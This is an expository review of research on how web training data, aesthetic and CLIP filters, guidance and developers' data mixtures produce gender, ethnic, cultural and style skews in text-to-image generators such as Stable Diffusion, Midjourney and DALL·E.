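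There may not be a sharp threshold. If likeness improves steadily with the logarithm of the count, as in the face study by Udandarao and colleagues, names with low counts will still score lower than names with high counts, and the algorithm can still find a point that divides them. The celebrity threshold for Stable Diffusion 1 is also 56% higher than the one for politicians, although both involve human faces. It therefore seems safer to treat 364 as a rough guide to where likenesses become noticeable than as a number below which nobody can be imitated.

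The thresholds apply only to pictures scattered through a huge training set. Ren and colleagues' adapters learned a painter's style from an average of 22 paintings because their training concentrated on those few works. The study also tested no fictional characters. If they behave like real people, almost any famous one will be over the threshold. Baio found 520 captions naming Mickey Mouse in a sample about half a percent the size of LAION's English collection.

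### From gender in the data to gender in the pictures

A model that can draw both male and female nurses may still draw only women when the prompt says "nurse". Girrbach and colleagues used their gender labels for LAION-400M to test whether such defaults follow the data. They started with words for social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the pictures whose captions contain it, kept those that show only women or only men, and calculated the share that show women.

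They then used Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 to generate pictures for 3,710 categories, with the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the category name. They kept only pictures showing exactly one person of clear gender and aimed for 100 per category from each model, or 742,000 in total. The main comparison with the training data covers 2,261 categories, each of which appears at least 100 times in LAION-400M.

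For both Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, the share of women in the data had a correlation of 0.80 with the share in the outputs. A linear fit gave an R² of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. For CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, the team measured whether each word scored higher with pictures of women or with pictures of men. R² for these models ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the test pictures, and was highest with pictures from LAION-400M itself.

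R² measures how much a line improves on a simple guess:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors using the line / sum of squared errors using the average)

Predicting the share of women that Stable Diffusion draws for each category from their share in the data gives 64% less squared error than guessing the overall average every time. The paper's abstract describes this as predicting "60-70% of gender bias", which is easy to misread as a claim that the data cause 60–70% of the bias.

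R² measures how closely the model's percentages fit a straight line when plotted against those in the training data, so it can be high even when the model exaggerates or shifts them. Suppose the training pictures for "nurse", "teacher" and "engineer" show women 80%, 60% and 20% of the time, and a model draws women 95%, 65% and 5% of the time. The three points lie exactly on a line, so R² is 1, even though the model has exaggerated every skew. R² would also be 1 if the model drew women 60%, 40% and 0% of the time, which is 20 points below the training data in every category.

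The other 36% doesn't measure what the model adds, either. Some of it must come from labelling errors and chance, since each estimate for the model is based on about 100 pictures. Some may also come from the choice of dataset, since the counts are from LAION-400M and Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B. Fitting a curve instead of a line raised R² by only one to three percentage points. Still, a simple count predicts the gender in the outputs quite well across more than 2,000 words.

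The team's results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who weren't labelled White. The study therefore doesn't show whether the strong link between crime words and Middle Eastern faces in LAION-400M also appears in Stable Diffusion's pictures.

### Nationality and nudity

A link between nationality and explicit content showed up clearly in both the training data and the models' output. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) searched LAION's English collection for the 100 pictures that CLIP places closest to phrases such as "japanese body", for each of 50 countries. On average, 22% of the pictures were explicit. For Japan, the figure was over 90%. Indonesia, Thailand and India were also in the top five.

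The team then gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the same phrases and generated 100 pictures for each country. Software that detects exposed genitals flagged over 75% of the pictures for Japan, compared with an average of 35%. The average is higher than in the data and Japan's figure is lower, but these differences don't show that the model amplified or reduced such content, because the 100 pictures in the data closest to a phrase aren't a random sample of what the model learned about it. The more reliable finding is that Japan is far above the average in both sets.

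Anime could be part of the reason. It was the top topic for people labelled East Asian in LAION-400M, some of it is pornographic, and its captions may well include the word "Japanese". Schramowski and colleagues did not test this, because they did not sort the explicit pictures into drawings and photographs. They attribute the result to the sexualised portrayal of Asian women in Western countries and on the English-speaking web. The high figures for Indonesia, Thailand and India support their explanation, since none of those countries is known for anime. But anime might still explain some of Japan's lead over the other three. Somebody could classify Japan's 100 pictures in under ten minutes, at the speed Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted pictures by style.

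The paper also makes a comparison closer to an experiment, between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and version 2, whose developers filtered sexual pictures out of its training data. In matching tests, the average share of explicit pictures for the 50 countries fell from 36% with version 1.4 to 12% with version 2. The filter is the obvious explanation, but version 2 also has a different text encoder, which may account for part of the drop. On a broader set of prompts chosen because they tend to produce sexual content, the share of inappropriate pictures fell only from 35% to 29%.

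### How much of the amplification is real?

If a model learns to match its training data, it shouldn't exaggerate the skews in them, yet many studies report that Stable Diffusion does. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined this puzzle with 62 occupations. They wrote four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of" followed by the occupation, and generated 500 pictures for each combination. They compared these with the pictures for 500 random LAION captions that mention the occupation, and calculated:

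amplification = |% women in outputs − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

Women make up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those that Stable Diffusion generates. These shares are 25 and 40 points below an even split, so the amplification for engineers is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average amplification across occupations was 12.57 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4, excluding occupations that leaned towards men in one set of pictures and women in the other.

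But unlike the prompts, about 60% of the captions indicate the person's gender, and they do so more often when that gender is unexpected for the job. In the training data, 68% of captions for female mechanics include a gendered word or name, compared with 30% for male mechanics.

Suppose 20 of 100 mechanics in the training pictures are women. Removing the pictures whose captions indicate gender leaves about 6 women and 56 men, so women make up about 10% of the mechanics with neutral captions. A model that reproduced this group perfectly would draw women about 10% of the time. A researcher who compared that with the original 20% would conclude that the model had amplified the skew.

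Among training pictures of engineers, women make up 40% of those whose captions indicate gender and 10% of the rest. Women are also 10% of the engineers in the outputs, so the difference between the two groups of captions accounts for the whole gap between the training data and the outputs.

Captions also use words in ways that short prompts don't. A "president" in LAION may run a business association or a basketball team, but Stable Diffusion usually draws the leader of a country. The team therefore used a language model to find the captions most similar to each prompt and repeated the comparison using those captions.

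| What the team compared with the outputs | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Random captions without gender indicators | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Most similar captions without gender indicators | 4.35 |
| Random captions, also used as the prompts | 0.68 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappears when the training captions resemble the prompts. The last row slightly understates the amplification, because many of those captions state the gender and the model nearly always generates images that match. For captions without gender indicators, amplification was still small, at 2.05 points.

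The remaining amplification depends heavily on the prompt's wording. With the closest neutral captions, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Stable Diffusion generated mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work". Guidance could explain some of the remaining amplification, but Seshadri and colleagues did not vary it, and they could not isolate the effect of the text encoder.

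In their 2026 survey, Smith and colleagues still present the uncorrected comparison for engineers, 25% and 10%, as an example of a model amplifying its data. The original paper used these figures to show how a false impression of amplification arises.

The problem also affects the comparison by Girrbach and colleagues, who counted every caption containing a category word, including those that state the person's gender. Counting only neutral captions might predict the outputs better. A similar comparison for styles would have to measure the share of drawings among images whose captions don't mention a style. None of these five studies did so, so they offer only an analogy with gender to support the idea that anime in the data leads to unrequested anime.

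### Causes that the counts can't separate

Famous people have more pictures in the training data than obscure people do, but their pictures may also be clearer and more varied, and the captions may name them more reliably. Any of these differences could help a model produce a better likeness. A correlation between picture counts and the quality of likenesses includes all such effects, even if the researcher intended to measure only the effect of the count.

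Stable Diffusion 1's text encoder is the hardest influence to rule out, because OpenAI never published the encoder's training data. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept counts correlated at 0.63 to 0.97 across four web datasets, even though the datasets were collected and filtered differently. A person who is common in LAION is therefore probably common in OpenAI's data too. If Stable Diffusion draws that person well, the cause could be the encoder's training on the name, the generator's training on the face, or both. The association of "nurse" with women could likewise come from either dataset.

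Imitation thresholds are higher for Stable Diffusion 2.1, and Verma and colleagues suspect that its different encoder is the reason. To check this, they compared versions 1.1 to 1.5, which share an encoder, and found nearly the same threshold for politicians in all of them. But those versions were also trained on largely the same images, so the comparison can't separate the encoder's effect from that of the data.

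The training experiments show that adding pictures can improve a model, as when adding drawings restored CLIP's ability to recognise them. But the correlations can't show how much a particular model would change if the count for a single subject changed. According to the trend for the CC-3M model, halving the number of pictures of a bird from 2,000 to 1,000 would lower accuracy by about 3 or 4 points. If part of the trend comes from other advantages that common subjects have, the real loss would be smaller.

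## Tests of released image generators

Comparing how often something appears in the training data with how often it appears in a model's pictures requires access to the data, which the companies behind Midjourney, ChatGPT and Gemini don't provide. But anyone can prompt their generators and count what appears in the pictures. Users can learn from such tests what to expect from a product, though they learn much less about the cause of any skew.

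### The same jobs in anime and realistic styles

*Comparing Occupational Gender Bias in AI-Generated Anime-style and Realistic Illustrations*, a 2025 study, tested whether asking for an anime style changes who appears in a picture. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 3.5, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Illustrious, an open model specialised in anime. They generated pictures of ten occupations, with ten people per prompt, and compared the balance of men and women and details such as crossed arms.

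The anime-style pictures had the larger gender imbalance. For example, women especially predominated in the pictures of nurses. Conventions of Japanese anime also shaped the pictures across occupations.

Entanglement would produce this result. If most anime nurses in the training data are young women, a request for anime brings in their gender along with the large eyes and flat colours. The output is skewed relative to real hospitals, but a model that draws only female anime nurses may be reproducing the genre accurately.

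The study is too small to give reliable figures for any one occupation. If a model draws women half the time, a group of ten will still contain at least seven women or at least seven men about a third of the time. People drawn from a single prompt may also resemble each other more than people in ten separate portraits would. Pooling the occupations gives about 100 people per system in each style, so the overall direction is more reliable. Illustrious is an anime model, however, so a difference between it and a general model could come from the model rather than the style. ChatGPT and Gemini are the better test because they can draw in both styles.

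### Models tuned for a style

Hobbyists have published thousands of models like Illustrious, many of them made by training a general model further on one kind of picture. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) tested 103 open models released between August 2022 and December 2024 by having each one draw 100 random objects three times.

"Bias" in their paper has nothing to do with gender or race. It combines three measures of how far the pictures stray from the prompt. Evenness describes how evenly the unrequested objects are spread over different kinds, and a higher value is better. The miss rate is the share of pictures in which a classifier doesn't recognise the requested object. The third measure, mismatch, compares the requested objects with those that a captioning model finds in the picture:

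mismatch = 1 − (number of objects in both lists / number of objects in either list)

If the prompt asks for an apple and the picture shows an apple on a tree, one object is in both lists and two are in either, so the mismatch is 0.5. The overall score is:

bias = −[ln(evenness) + ln(1 − mismatch) + ln(1 − miss rate)]

A lower score, meaning a more negative one, indicates less bias.

| Type of model | Evenness | Mismatch | Miss rate | Bias score |
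|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 10.8 | 0.52 | 0.2% | −1.60 |
| Photorealistic | 11.1 | 0.54 | 0.04% | −1.59 |
| Art other than anime | 10.0 | 0.62 | 5.4% | −1.16 |
| Anime and animation | 10.4 | 0.60 | 8.3% | −1.15 |

Evenness hardly differs between the types of model. Most of the gap between them comes from mismatches and misses, because some art and anime models draw certain characters or a certain style whatever the prompt. The worst anime model missed the requested object 79% of the time. But models of the same type vary widely, and the least biased of all 103 models was an art model called Inkpunk. Someone who downloads an anime model may also want much of this "bias".

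Over the 28 months, the art and anime models became more biased, while the general models became less biased, though not steadily. Mismatch fell from 0.56 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.53 in version 2.1 and 0.49 in version 3.5 Large. Vice and colleagues report evenness figures of 11.7, 11.8 and 11.6 for these versions, which is no improvement, although they write that evenness improved with each one. Stable Diffusion XL, released between versions 2.1 and 3.5, had a worse overall score (−1.45) than version 1.4 (−1.64).

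### What Midjourney draws when it doesn't know the words

Midjourney returns a picture even when it can't interpret anything in the prompt. Simonen, Kiviniemi and Oppenlaender (2025) studied what those pictures show in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*. They wrote 110 prompts that someone might type but that Midjourney 6.1 probably couldn't interpret, including invented names, corrupted words, web addresses and Finnish words such as "hevonen" (horse). They favoured prompts with no match in a search of billions of web captions. Midjourney makes four pictures per prompt, for a total of 440.

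Two of the researchers grouped the pictures by eye and found ten "default images" that recurred across unrelated prompts with only small variations. They named one of the most frequent "Lady-Birdhead". The ten are mostly surreal and painterly, and often combine people with animals, trees or flowers.

Some of the repetition arises because the team used the same seed, the number that fixes the random noise a picture starts from, for all these pictures. A barely learned caption has little effect, so the same noise should lead to nearly the same picture. When the team changed the seed, the pictures changed too, but portraits of women and birds kept appearing. These recurring subjects are better evidence of a default than the near-identical pictures.

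The results also suggest that the default output isn't simply a sample of the web, which should include product photographs and presentation slides as well as women and birds. The team had set Midjourney's "stylize" control to zero, so that setting doesn't explain the painterly look, but tuning on people's preferences might.

Default images disappeared when the unknown word appeared in a longer prompt with familiar words, so most users will rarely see one. Versions 6.0 and 6.1 gave the same default images, while versions 5.1 and 5.2 gave different, more surreal ones. Simonen and colleagues expect default images to become rarer as models learn more words, but they didn't measure how often each version produced them.

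They also showed 48 people four pictures with prompts and asked them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7. A picture that matched its prompt averaged 4.6, and a default image averaged 2.4. For the other two, the team had secretly replaced part of the prompt with the made-up word "greagoft" before generating the picture. Replacing "leaves and flowers" gave a visibly wrong picture, which averaged 2.6. Replacing the raven on a woman's head changed the picture so little that it averaged 4.9, slightly more than the true match. People evidently objected to mismatches they could see. Each condition had only one picture, so some of the difference may come from how attractive each picture was.

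### Drawings nobody asked for

The Midjourney study comes close to measuring a default style, but it used deliberately obscure prompts. For most people, it would be more useful to know how often an ordinary prompt such as "a cat" or "a girl with a sword" produces a drawing or anime, but none of the tests described here counted this.

Many of these tests could not have detected a skew toward drawings, because their prompts ask for a photograph. That is sensible when the goal is to get clear faces to classify, but it suppresses the skew. If adding "photo" to a prompt reduces drawings as much as theory predicts, a model could produce cartoons for half of all prompts that don't specify a medium and still produce none in these tests.

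An unrequested style can appear even in photographs. *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) describes software that searches for prompts with unusually narrow results. A language model writes variations on a prompt that differ in features such as gender, style or surroundings, and CLIP checks which variations the generated pictures fail to cover. For "A photo of a nurse", the vast majority of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures were in black and white, while FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast model from Black Forest Labs, often added a mask. The word "photo" doesn't specify colour, and many of the nurses in the training data may come from old photographs. That would be the same mechanism that produces anime for "girl with a sword".

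Cohen and colleagues also varied the guidance scale for 45 prompts on three Stable Diffusion models. Results became less varied as guidance increased, which supports the theory that guidance exaggerates the models' defaults.

The pictures needed to count how often image generators produce drawings when the prompt doesn't request one already exist. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) generated about 3.2 million pictures for *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, using five open models from the Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 families. Each model produced 200 pictures for each of 3,217 prompts. The prompts describe everyday situations, such as a person mowing the lawn, and their templates don't mention a style. The classifiers that sorted LAION-400M into natural images and renditions could sort these pictures too.

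### Rare things from many countries

Judging by concept counts, generators should struggle with things that seldom appear on the English-speaking web. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 300 cultural items from 64 countries, 50 each from food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people.

One item is banku, a kind of dumpling from Ghana. A prompt with only its name produced a picture of a bank, and adding "Ghana" produced a man. Food appeared only when the prompt also said that banku is a dumpling, and it looked like a generic dumpling instead of a Ghanaian one. Users can therefore get closer to the right picture by explaining the word, but they can't make up for the model's lack of knowledge about the dish.

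For three of the models, the team hired three people from each country to rate the pictures of that country's items from 1 to 5.

| Question to the raters | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | FLUX.1 dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that this could be found in your country? | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.99 |
| How similar is it to four real pictures of the item? | 2.09 | 2.16 | 2.40 |
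| How likely is it to show the named item? | 2.18 | 2.25 | 2.53 |

Every average score is below the middle of the scale. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored only about a quarter to a third of a point higher than version 1.5, and the gap between FLUX.1 dev and version 1.5 is small enough to be due to chance. In a public ranking where people choose the better of two pictures, version 3.5's score implies that it would beat version 1.5 about 93% of the time. General picture quality has thus improved far more than accuracy on rare items. The rough rule that each tenfold increase in pictures raises accuracy by the same amount would help explain this, since a larger crawl adds few pictures of rare items.

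Rege and colleagues tested six systems in all, using automatic scores for the others. Safety filters in OpenAI's DALL-E 3 blocked 17% of the requested pictures. The automatic scores are less trustworthy than the human ratings, since even the best had a rank correlation of only about 0.5 with human judgement. One scorer, a version of CLIP trained on LAION's English pairs, also ranked all three Stable Diffusion models above their three competitors. At least the oldest of those models was trained on the same pairs, so it and the scorer may share mistakes about what a Ghanaian dumpling looks like.

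### Generators and a search engine

*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) compared generated pictures with image search results on 160 topics. Porikli and Porikli generated over 16,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, collected 8,000 from Google Images with the same prompts, and had people label what the pictures showed.

The largest difference was for prompts about places. For pleasant places, such as a beautiful town, 99% of both generators' pictures showed a Western setting. About 62% of Google's pictures did, while 30% showed Asia and 8% the Middle East. For unpleasant places, such as a slum, only a third of Stable Diffusion's pictures were Western. Google also showed much less racial difference between favourable and unfavourable prompts than the generators, but still leaned towards men for negative actions, traits and emotions.

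The comparison shows that a person looking for pictures of a beautiful town would see more of the world by searching Google than by using the generators. It doesn't prove that the generators exaggerated their training data, because neither Google's top results, which are ranked, nor LAION's collection is a random sample of the web.

The study also compares an older generator with a newer one.

| Prompts | What the pictures show | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Flux-1 |
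|---|---|---|---|
| High-income jobs | Men | 94% | 98% |
| High-income jobs | White people | 70% | 96% |
| Low-income jobs | Men | 85% | 80% |
| Low-income jobs | White people | 43% | 88% |
| Pleasant places | Western settings | 99% | 99% |

Flux-1 showed less racial difference between well-paid and badly paid jobs, but mainly because it drew White people for nearly everything. This would be an improvement on a measure of stereotyping alone but a decline on a measure of variety.

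Of the pictures Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated for "terrorist", 98% showed Middle Eastern people. In LAION-400M, crime words are strongly associated with Middle Eastern faces, and this result suggests that at least one such association reached the generator. The figure for Flux-1 is uncertain because Porikli and Porikli give 67% in their table but write that both models exceeded 90%.

### Gender in successive versions

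Gupta and Brown's *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) is the best comparison of versions. They generated 2,000 pictures with each of four Stable Diffusion models, covering 20 occupations and five phrasings that don't mention gender. They labelled the people with DeepFace, one of the tools used in the LAION-5B face audit. The last column shows how far the share of women in the pictures fell below their share in the same jobs in the United States.

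| Model | Men | White people | Shortfall of women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 56.7% | 27.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 57.1% | 27.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 60.7% | 31.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 62.0% | 20.4 |

The choice of jobs doesn't explain why most of the generated people were men, since women hold half the jobs in these 20 occupations on average. Even in the ten jobs that Gupta and Brown selected as historically female, 57.6% of the people were men. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium improved on this, with men making up 45% of its teachers and social workers, compared with more than 70% in the three earlier models. But 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80–88%, and the share of White people rose slightly.

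The levels in the table are less certain than the changes. DeepFace labelled considerably more of the same LAION-5B faces as men than another tool did, so it may overstate the share of men here too. Gupta and Brown checked 50 pictures by hand and agreed with 48 of the labels, which suggests that any such error is modest. They also ran every model at 512 by 512 pixels, although Stable Diffusion XL, which came out worst, normally produces pictures twice as wide and high. This could have affected its results.

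Wording mattered more in the newer models. The standard deviation of the male share across the five phrasings rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so a test with a single phrasing could easily rank two models in the wrong order.

The skew extends well beyond jobs. Girrbach and colleagues analysed 2.29 million pictures from five models in the Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 families, after removing those without a clear gender. Women made up about 88% of the people caring for babies, but 3% of those mowing lawns, 8% of those maintaining cars and 10% of those watching films. The five models gave similar results. Places skewed towards men even more than activities did.

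Tests of closed systems are much smaller. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports one Midjourney picture for each of 134 prompts, covering 67 occupations in two phrasings. Men appeared in 73.9% of the pictures, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The share was 82.1% when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7% when it described the role, again suggesting that the results depend heavily on wording.

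Gupta and Brown also generated 100 pictures with OpenAI's GPT-image-1 and report 68.5% men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models on the same five jobs. This probably overstates OpenAI's advantage, because the five jobs were the ones on which Stable Diffusion had been most stereotyped. A different model with an equally large skew overall could look better on them. The 68.5% figure also needs correcting, since a share of 100 pictures must be a whole percentage.

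Users can counteract many of these defaults by stating what they want. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested prompts that asked for diversity on five models, including DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen 4, and found that such prompts could substantially change the mix of people in the images. This fits the theory that skew is largest in the details a prompt doesn't specify.

Published tests lag behind the products. Gupta and Brown's paper appeared in September 2026 but tested Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, from 2024, and GPT-image-1, from 2025. The evidence supports a modest reduction in gender skew for some models up to 2025, but does not show a comparable improvement for race or for Western settings. Generators released in late 2026 remain largely untested for these skews.

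### Why outputs don't identify the cause

Suppose a closed generator draws men for 80% of "engineer" prompts. At least three different causes could produce that same test result. The training pictures captioned "engineer" might show 80% men, and the model might reproduce that share. Those pictures might instead show 67% men in a dataset that is evenly split between men and women overall. The word "engineer" would then double the odds of a man to 2:1, and guidance at w = 2 would double them again to 4:1, which is also 80%. Or the training pictures could be balanced, and a reward model, a safety rule or software that rewrites prompts could have introduced the skew later.

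Generating more pictures doesn't help choose between the explanations. A million portraits of engineers would only measure the 80% figure very precisely. Comparing versions of a generator doesn't isolate the effect of the crawl either, because a new version usually changes the captions, the text encoder and the network along with the training pictures.

Researchers who control a generator's settings can rule out some causes of skewed pictures. With an open model, they can turn guidance down, replace the encoder or inspect the exact prompt that reaches the network. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they can also search the LAION captions for "engineer" and look at the matching pictures. Outsiders can do almost none of this with Midjourney or GPT-image-1, so a skew in those generators' pictures may be consistent with a skewed crawl but can't show that the crawl caused it.

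## Filters, preference scores and safety rules as other causes

After a web crawl, developers make many choices that can skew the pictures a model produces. They filter the crawled pictures, decide how often to use each kind in training, adjust the trained model to people's preferences and add software that changes users' prompts. If these choices cause most of the skew, the web's mix of pictures matters much less than it would seem from looking at the training data alone.

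A filter changes the mix according to a simple rule:

odds of a kind of picture after the filter = odds before × (its pass rate / pass rate of other pictures)

A filter changes the mix of content in a dataset only if some kinds of content pass at higher rates than others. Discarding 90% of every kind of content would leave the proportions unchanged. Several teams have measured whether pass rates differ.

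### Whose taste the aesthetic filter follows

Stable Diffusion 1 was trained mostly on images that LAION's aesthetic model had scored 5 or higher. Taylor and colleagues traced the ratings used to train the aesthetic model.

| Pictures | Number | Who rated them | Average ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from the contest site dpchallenge.com | 255,530 | Members of the site | 210 |
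| AI-generated pictures | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| Logos and similar images from LAION-5B | 26,730 | 18 volunteers | 1.5 |

The photographers wrote in English and rated one another's work between 2002 and 2012. Among the AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings, and according to the notes published with their data, their taste leans towards fantasy and the "nerdy". Unlike the other raters, the contest voters judged each photograph against a theme. Photographs for themes such as fear tended to get lower scores, so the model may have learned to give lower scores to gloomy pictures in general.

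Taylor and colleagues studied how filtering by the model's scores changes a dataset. They compared LAION's pictures with English captions that score at least 4.5 with the small subset that score at least 6.5. The 25 largest websites supply about 36% of the larger set and 52% of the subset, where sites for artists and photographers are more prominent. Captions in the subset mention women more often than chance would predict, and men or LGBTQ+ people less often. "Woman" or "women" appears in 15,706 of the subset's roughly 625,000 captions, and "lesbian" or "lesbians" in 20.

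Taylor and colleagues attribute this to a male gaze, inherited from Western art and from the people who built the model. Another possible explanation is that painters and art photographers often use titles such as "Portrait of a Woman". A filter that selects their work would then favor titles containing "woman", however it treats other pictures of women. Either way, the word appears more often in the subset used for training.

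### Does the filter favour drawings?

Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 pictures of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the departments of African, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian art. They conclude that the model rates Western and Japanese art most highly, but the type of object probably explains part of the pattern. Greek and Roman art, which is also Western, had the lowest median score of the museum's 19 departments. Photographs of vases, armour and musical instruments also scored low, wherever the objects were made.

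The woodblock prints, like anime, rely on outlines and areas of flat colour. Hokusai alone made 32 of the 177 top pictures, so a flat style doesn't by itself lead to a low score.

Illustrations did much worse in a second collection, WikiArt, which holds 81,444 works by mainly Western artists.

| Genre in WikiArt | Pictures | Median score | Scored 6 or higher | Scored 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
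| Cityscape | 4,602 | 5.97 | 47% | 11.7% |
| Portrait | 14,112 | 5.90 | 40% | 4.9% |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 5.87 | 35% | 3.8% |
| Illustration | 1,902 | 5.36 | 7% | 0.6% |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0% | 0% |

The filter may still favour cartoons, even though only 11 of WikiArt's 1,902 illustrations (about one in 173) scored 6.5 or higher. That share seems low compared with famous paintings, but LAION applied the model to pictures from the web, and only about one in 3,700 of its English pictures scored that high.

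Stable Diffusion 1 used a cut-off of 5, so more than half of the illustrations, with their median of 5.36, would have passed. Only about a quarter of LAION's English pictures did. If drawings on the web scored like these illustrations, the filter would have roughly doubled their share of the training data.

Fan drawings and clip art may well score lower than the pictures in WikiArt, which are by established artists. The audit therefore shows that the filter rates realistic landscapes and portraits above illustrations, but not whether it rates illustrations above the product photographs and slides that fill much of the web. Ren and colleagues' estimate that a third of the filtered pictures contain art is consistent with either answer. Running the aesthetic model on the LAION pictures that Mayilvahanan and colleagues have already sorted by style could settle the question.

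The same model is still used to filter new datasets. From its two largest web sources, *MONET* dropped every picture that scored below 5 or was smaller than 512 by 512 pixels, which left about 91 million of 2.8 billion.

### Removing sexual pictures removed women

The clearest evidence that a filter can cause a skew comes from OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 account of how the company prepared data for an early image generator. OpenAI had built classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures. To test them, it trained two versions of GLIDE, a predecessor of DALL·E 2, with identical settings, one on all the data and the other on the filtered data.

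For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women. The filtered model drew almost nothing but men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. The company suggested that this was because the web shows women in sexualised ways more often, and because the classifiers might be biased against pictures of women.

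These percentages are too small to explain the result for CEOs. By the rule above, filtering multiplies the odds of a woman by 0.86 / 0.94, or about 0.91. If women had been 30% of the CEOs in the data, they would be about 28% after filtering. The filters may have removed far more women from the pictures that resemble CEOs than from the data as a whole, or guidance may have magnified a small change. OpenAI published no counts for the CEO prompt, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the comparison isolates the filter as its cause.

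OpenAI's remedy was to count some of the remaining pictures more than once. It trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, and gave each picture this weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Dogs are now a third of what remains, and counting each dog twice restores the balance. Reweighting the filtered data in this way shrank the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" to about 1%, and a retrained model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. Reweighting corrects only the skew that the filter added. It leaves the unfiltered model's tendency to depict CEOs as men, most of which OpenAI thought reflected the training data.

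According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images when it built DALL·E 3 and added narrower ones for the worst material, partly because the broad filters had made the earlier model less likely to draw women.

OpenAI also removed almost a quarter of the pictures in the DALL·E 2 data because they were near-duplicates. This works against the crawl's skew by taking away the extra weight of widely copied pictures. Before the change, a model sometimes reproduced training pictures exactly, and nearly all of these were simple vector graphics with many near-copies in the data. People slightly preferred the output of the model trained without the duplicates.

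### Whom the CLIP filter leaves out

*Who's in and who's out?* examines what CLIP filtering does to CommonPool, the 12.8 billion image-text pairs that the DataComp project collected from Common Crawl. DataComp keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores.

Pictures and captions related to LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries failed the filter more often than others. Pictures from stock agencies and from American and British news sites passed far more often than average. Some of the groups with low pass rates were already scarce before filtering, which the paper calls exclusion amplification. As a hypothetical example, if a group made up 4% of the candidates and had a pass rate of 20%, compared with 30% for everyone else, its share would fall to 2.7% after filtering.

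This result shows that the effects of the crawl are hard to separate from those of the developers' choices. Developers choose the filter, but CLIP learned to score matches from an earlier collection of web pictures, so a subject that was rare there may score badly in every later dataset filtered with CLIP. That may be why CLIP filtering lowered cultural diversity scores in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

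The audit measures the dataset, not a generator trained on it. It also uses words and software to infer people's identities, which introduces errors.

### Mixtures that developers choose

Early developers largely trained on whatever their filters left, while more recent ones set the proportions of different kinds of pictures. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives the rough make-up of the billions of pictures used to train Qwen-Image, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. About 55% fall under "nature", a broad category covering objects, landscapes, animals, food and interiors. Another 27% are "design", which covers posters, slides, screenshots, paintings and digital art, and 13% show people. The last 5% are synthetic pictures, made by placing text on backgrounds or in templates, that teach the model to render text. Alibaba's team excluded pictures made by other AI models.

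The 27% includes slides, which don't count as drawings here, and the team also found cartoon characters in its "people" category, so the figure shouldn't be read as the share of drawings. *MONET*, whose team sorted one collection in two ways, shows that even broad categories depend heavily on the sorting method.

| Dataset and method | People | Design, art and graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, its developers' categories | 13% | 27% |
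| MONET, sorted with CLIP | 22.5% | 9.3% |
| MONET, sorted with an object detector | 35.3% | 2.1% |

The object detector knows only 80 kinds of thing, and the only one that counts as design is a book.

Some of Qwen-Image's other filters may affect drawings more than its stated shares do. One removes pictures with unnaturally strong colours, which the team takes as a sign of artificial rendering, and another removes pictures with large uniform areas. Both could remove a flat, bright cartoon. Later in training, the team added pictures of subjects that the model drew badly, and its searches included cartoon characters, realistic portraits and celebrities. The number of cartoons in the final mix therefore depends on both the filters and these additions, and the Qwen-Image report doesn't give it.

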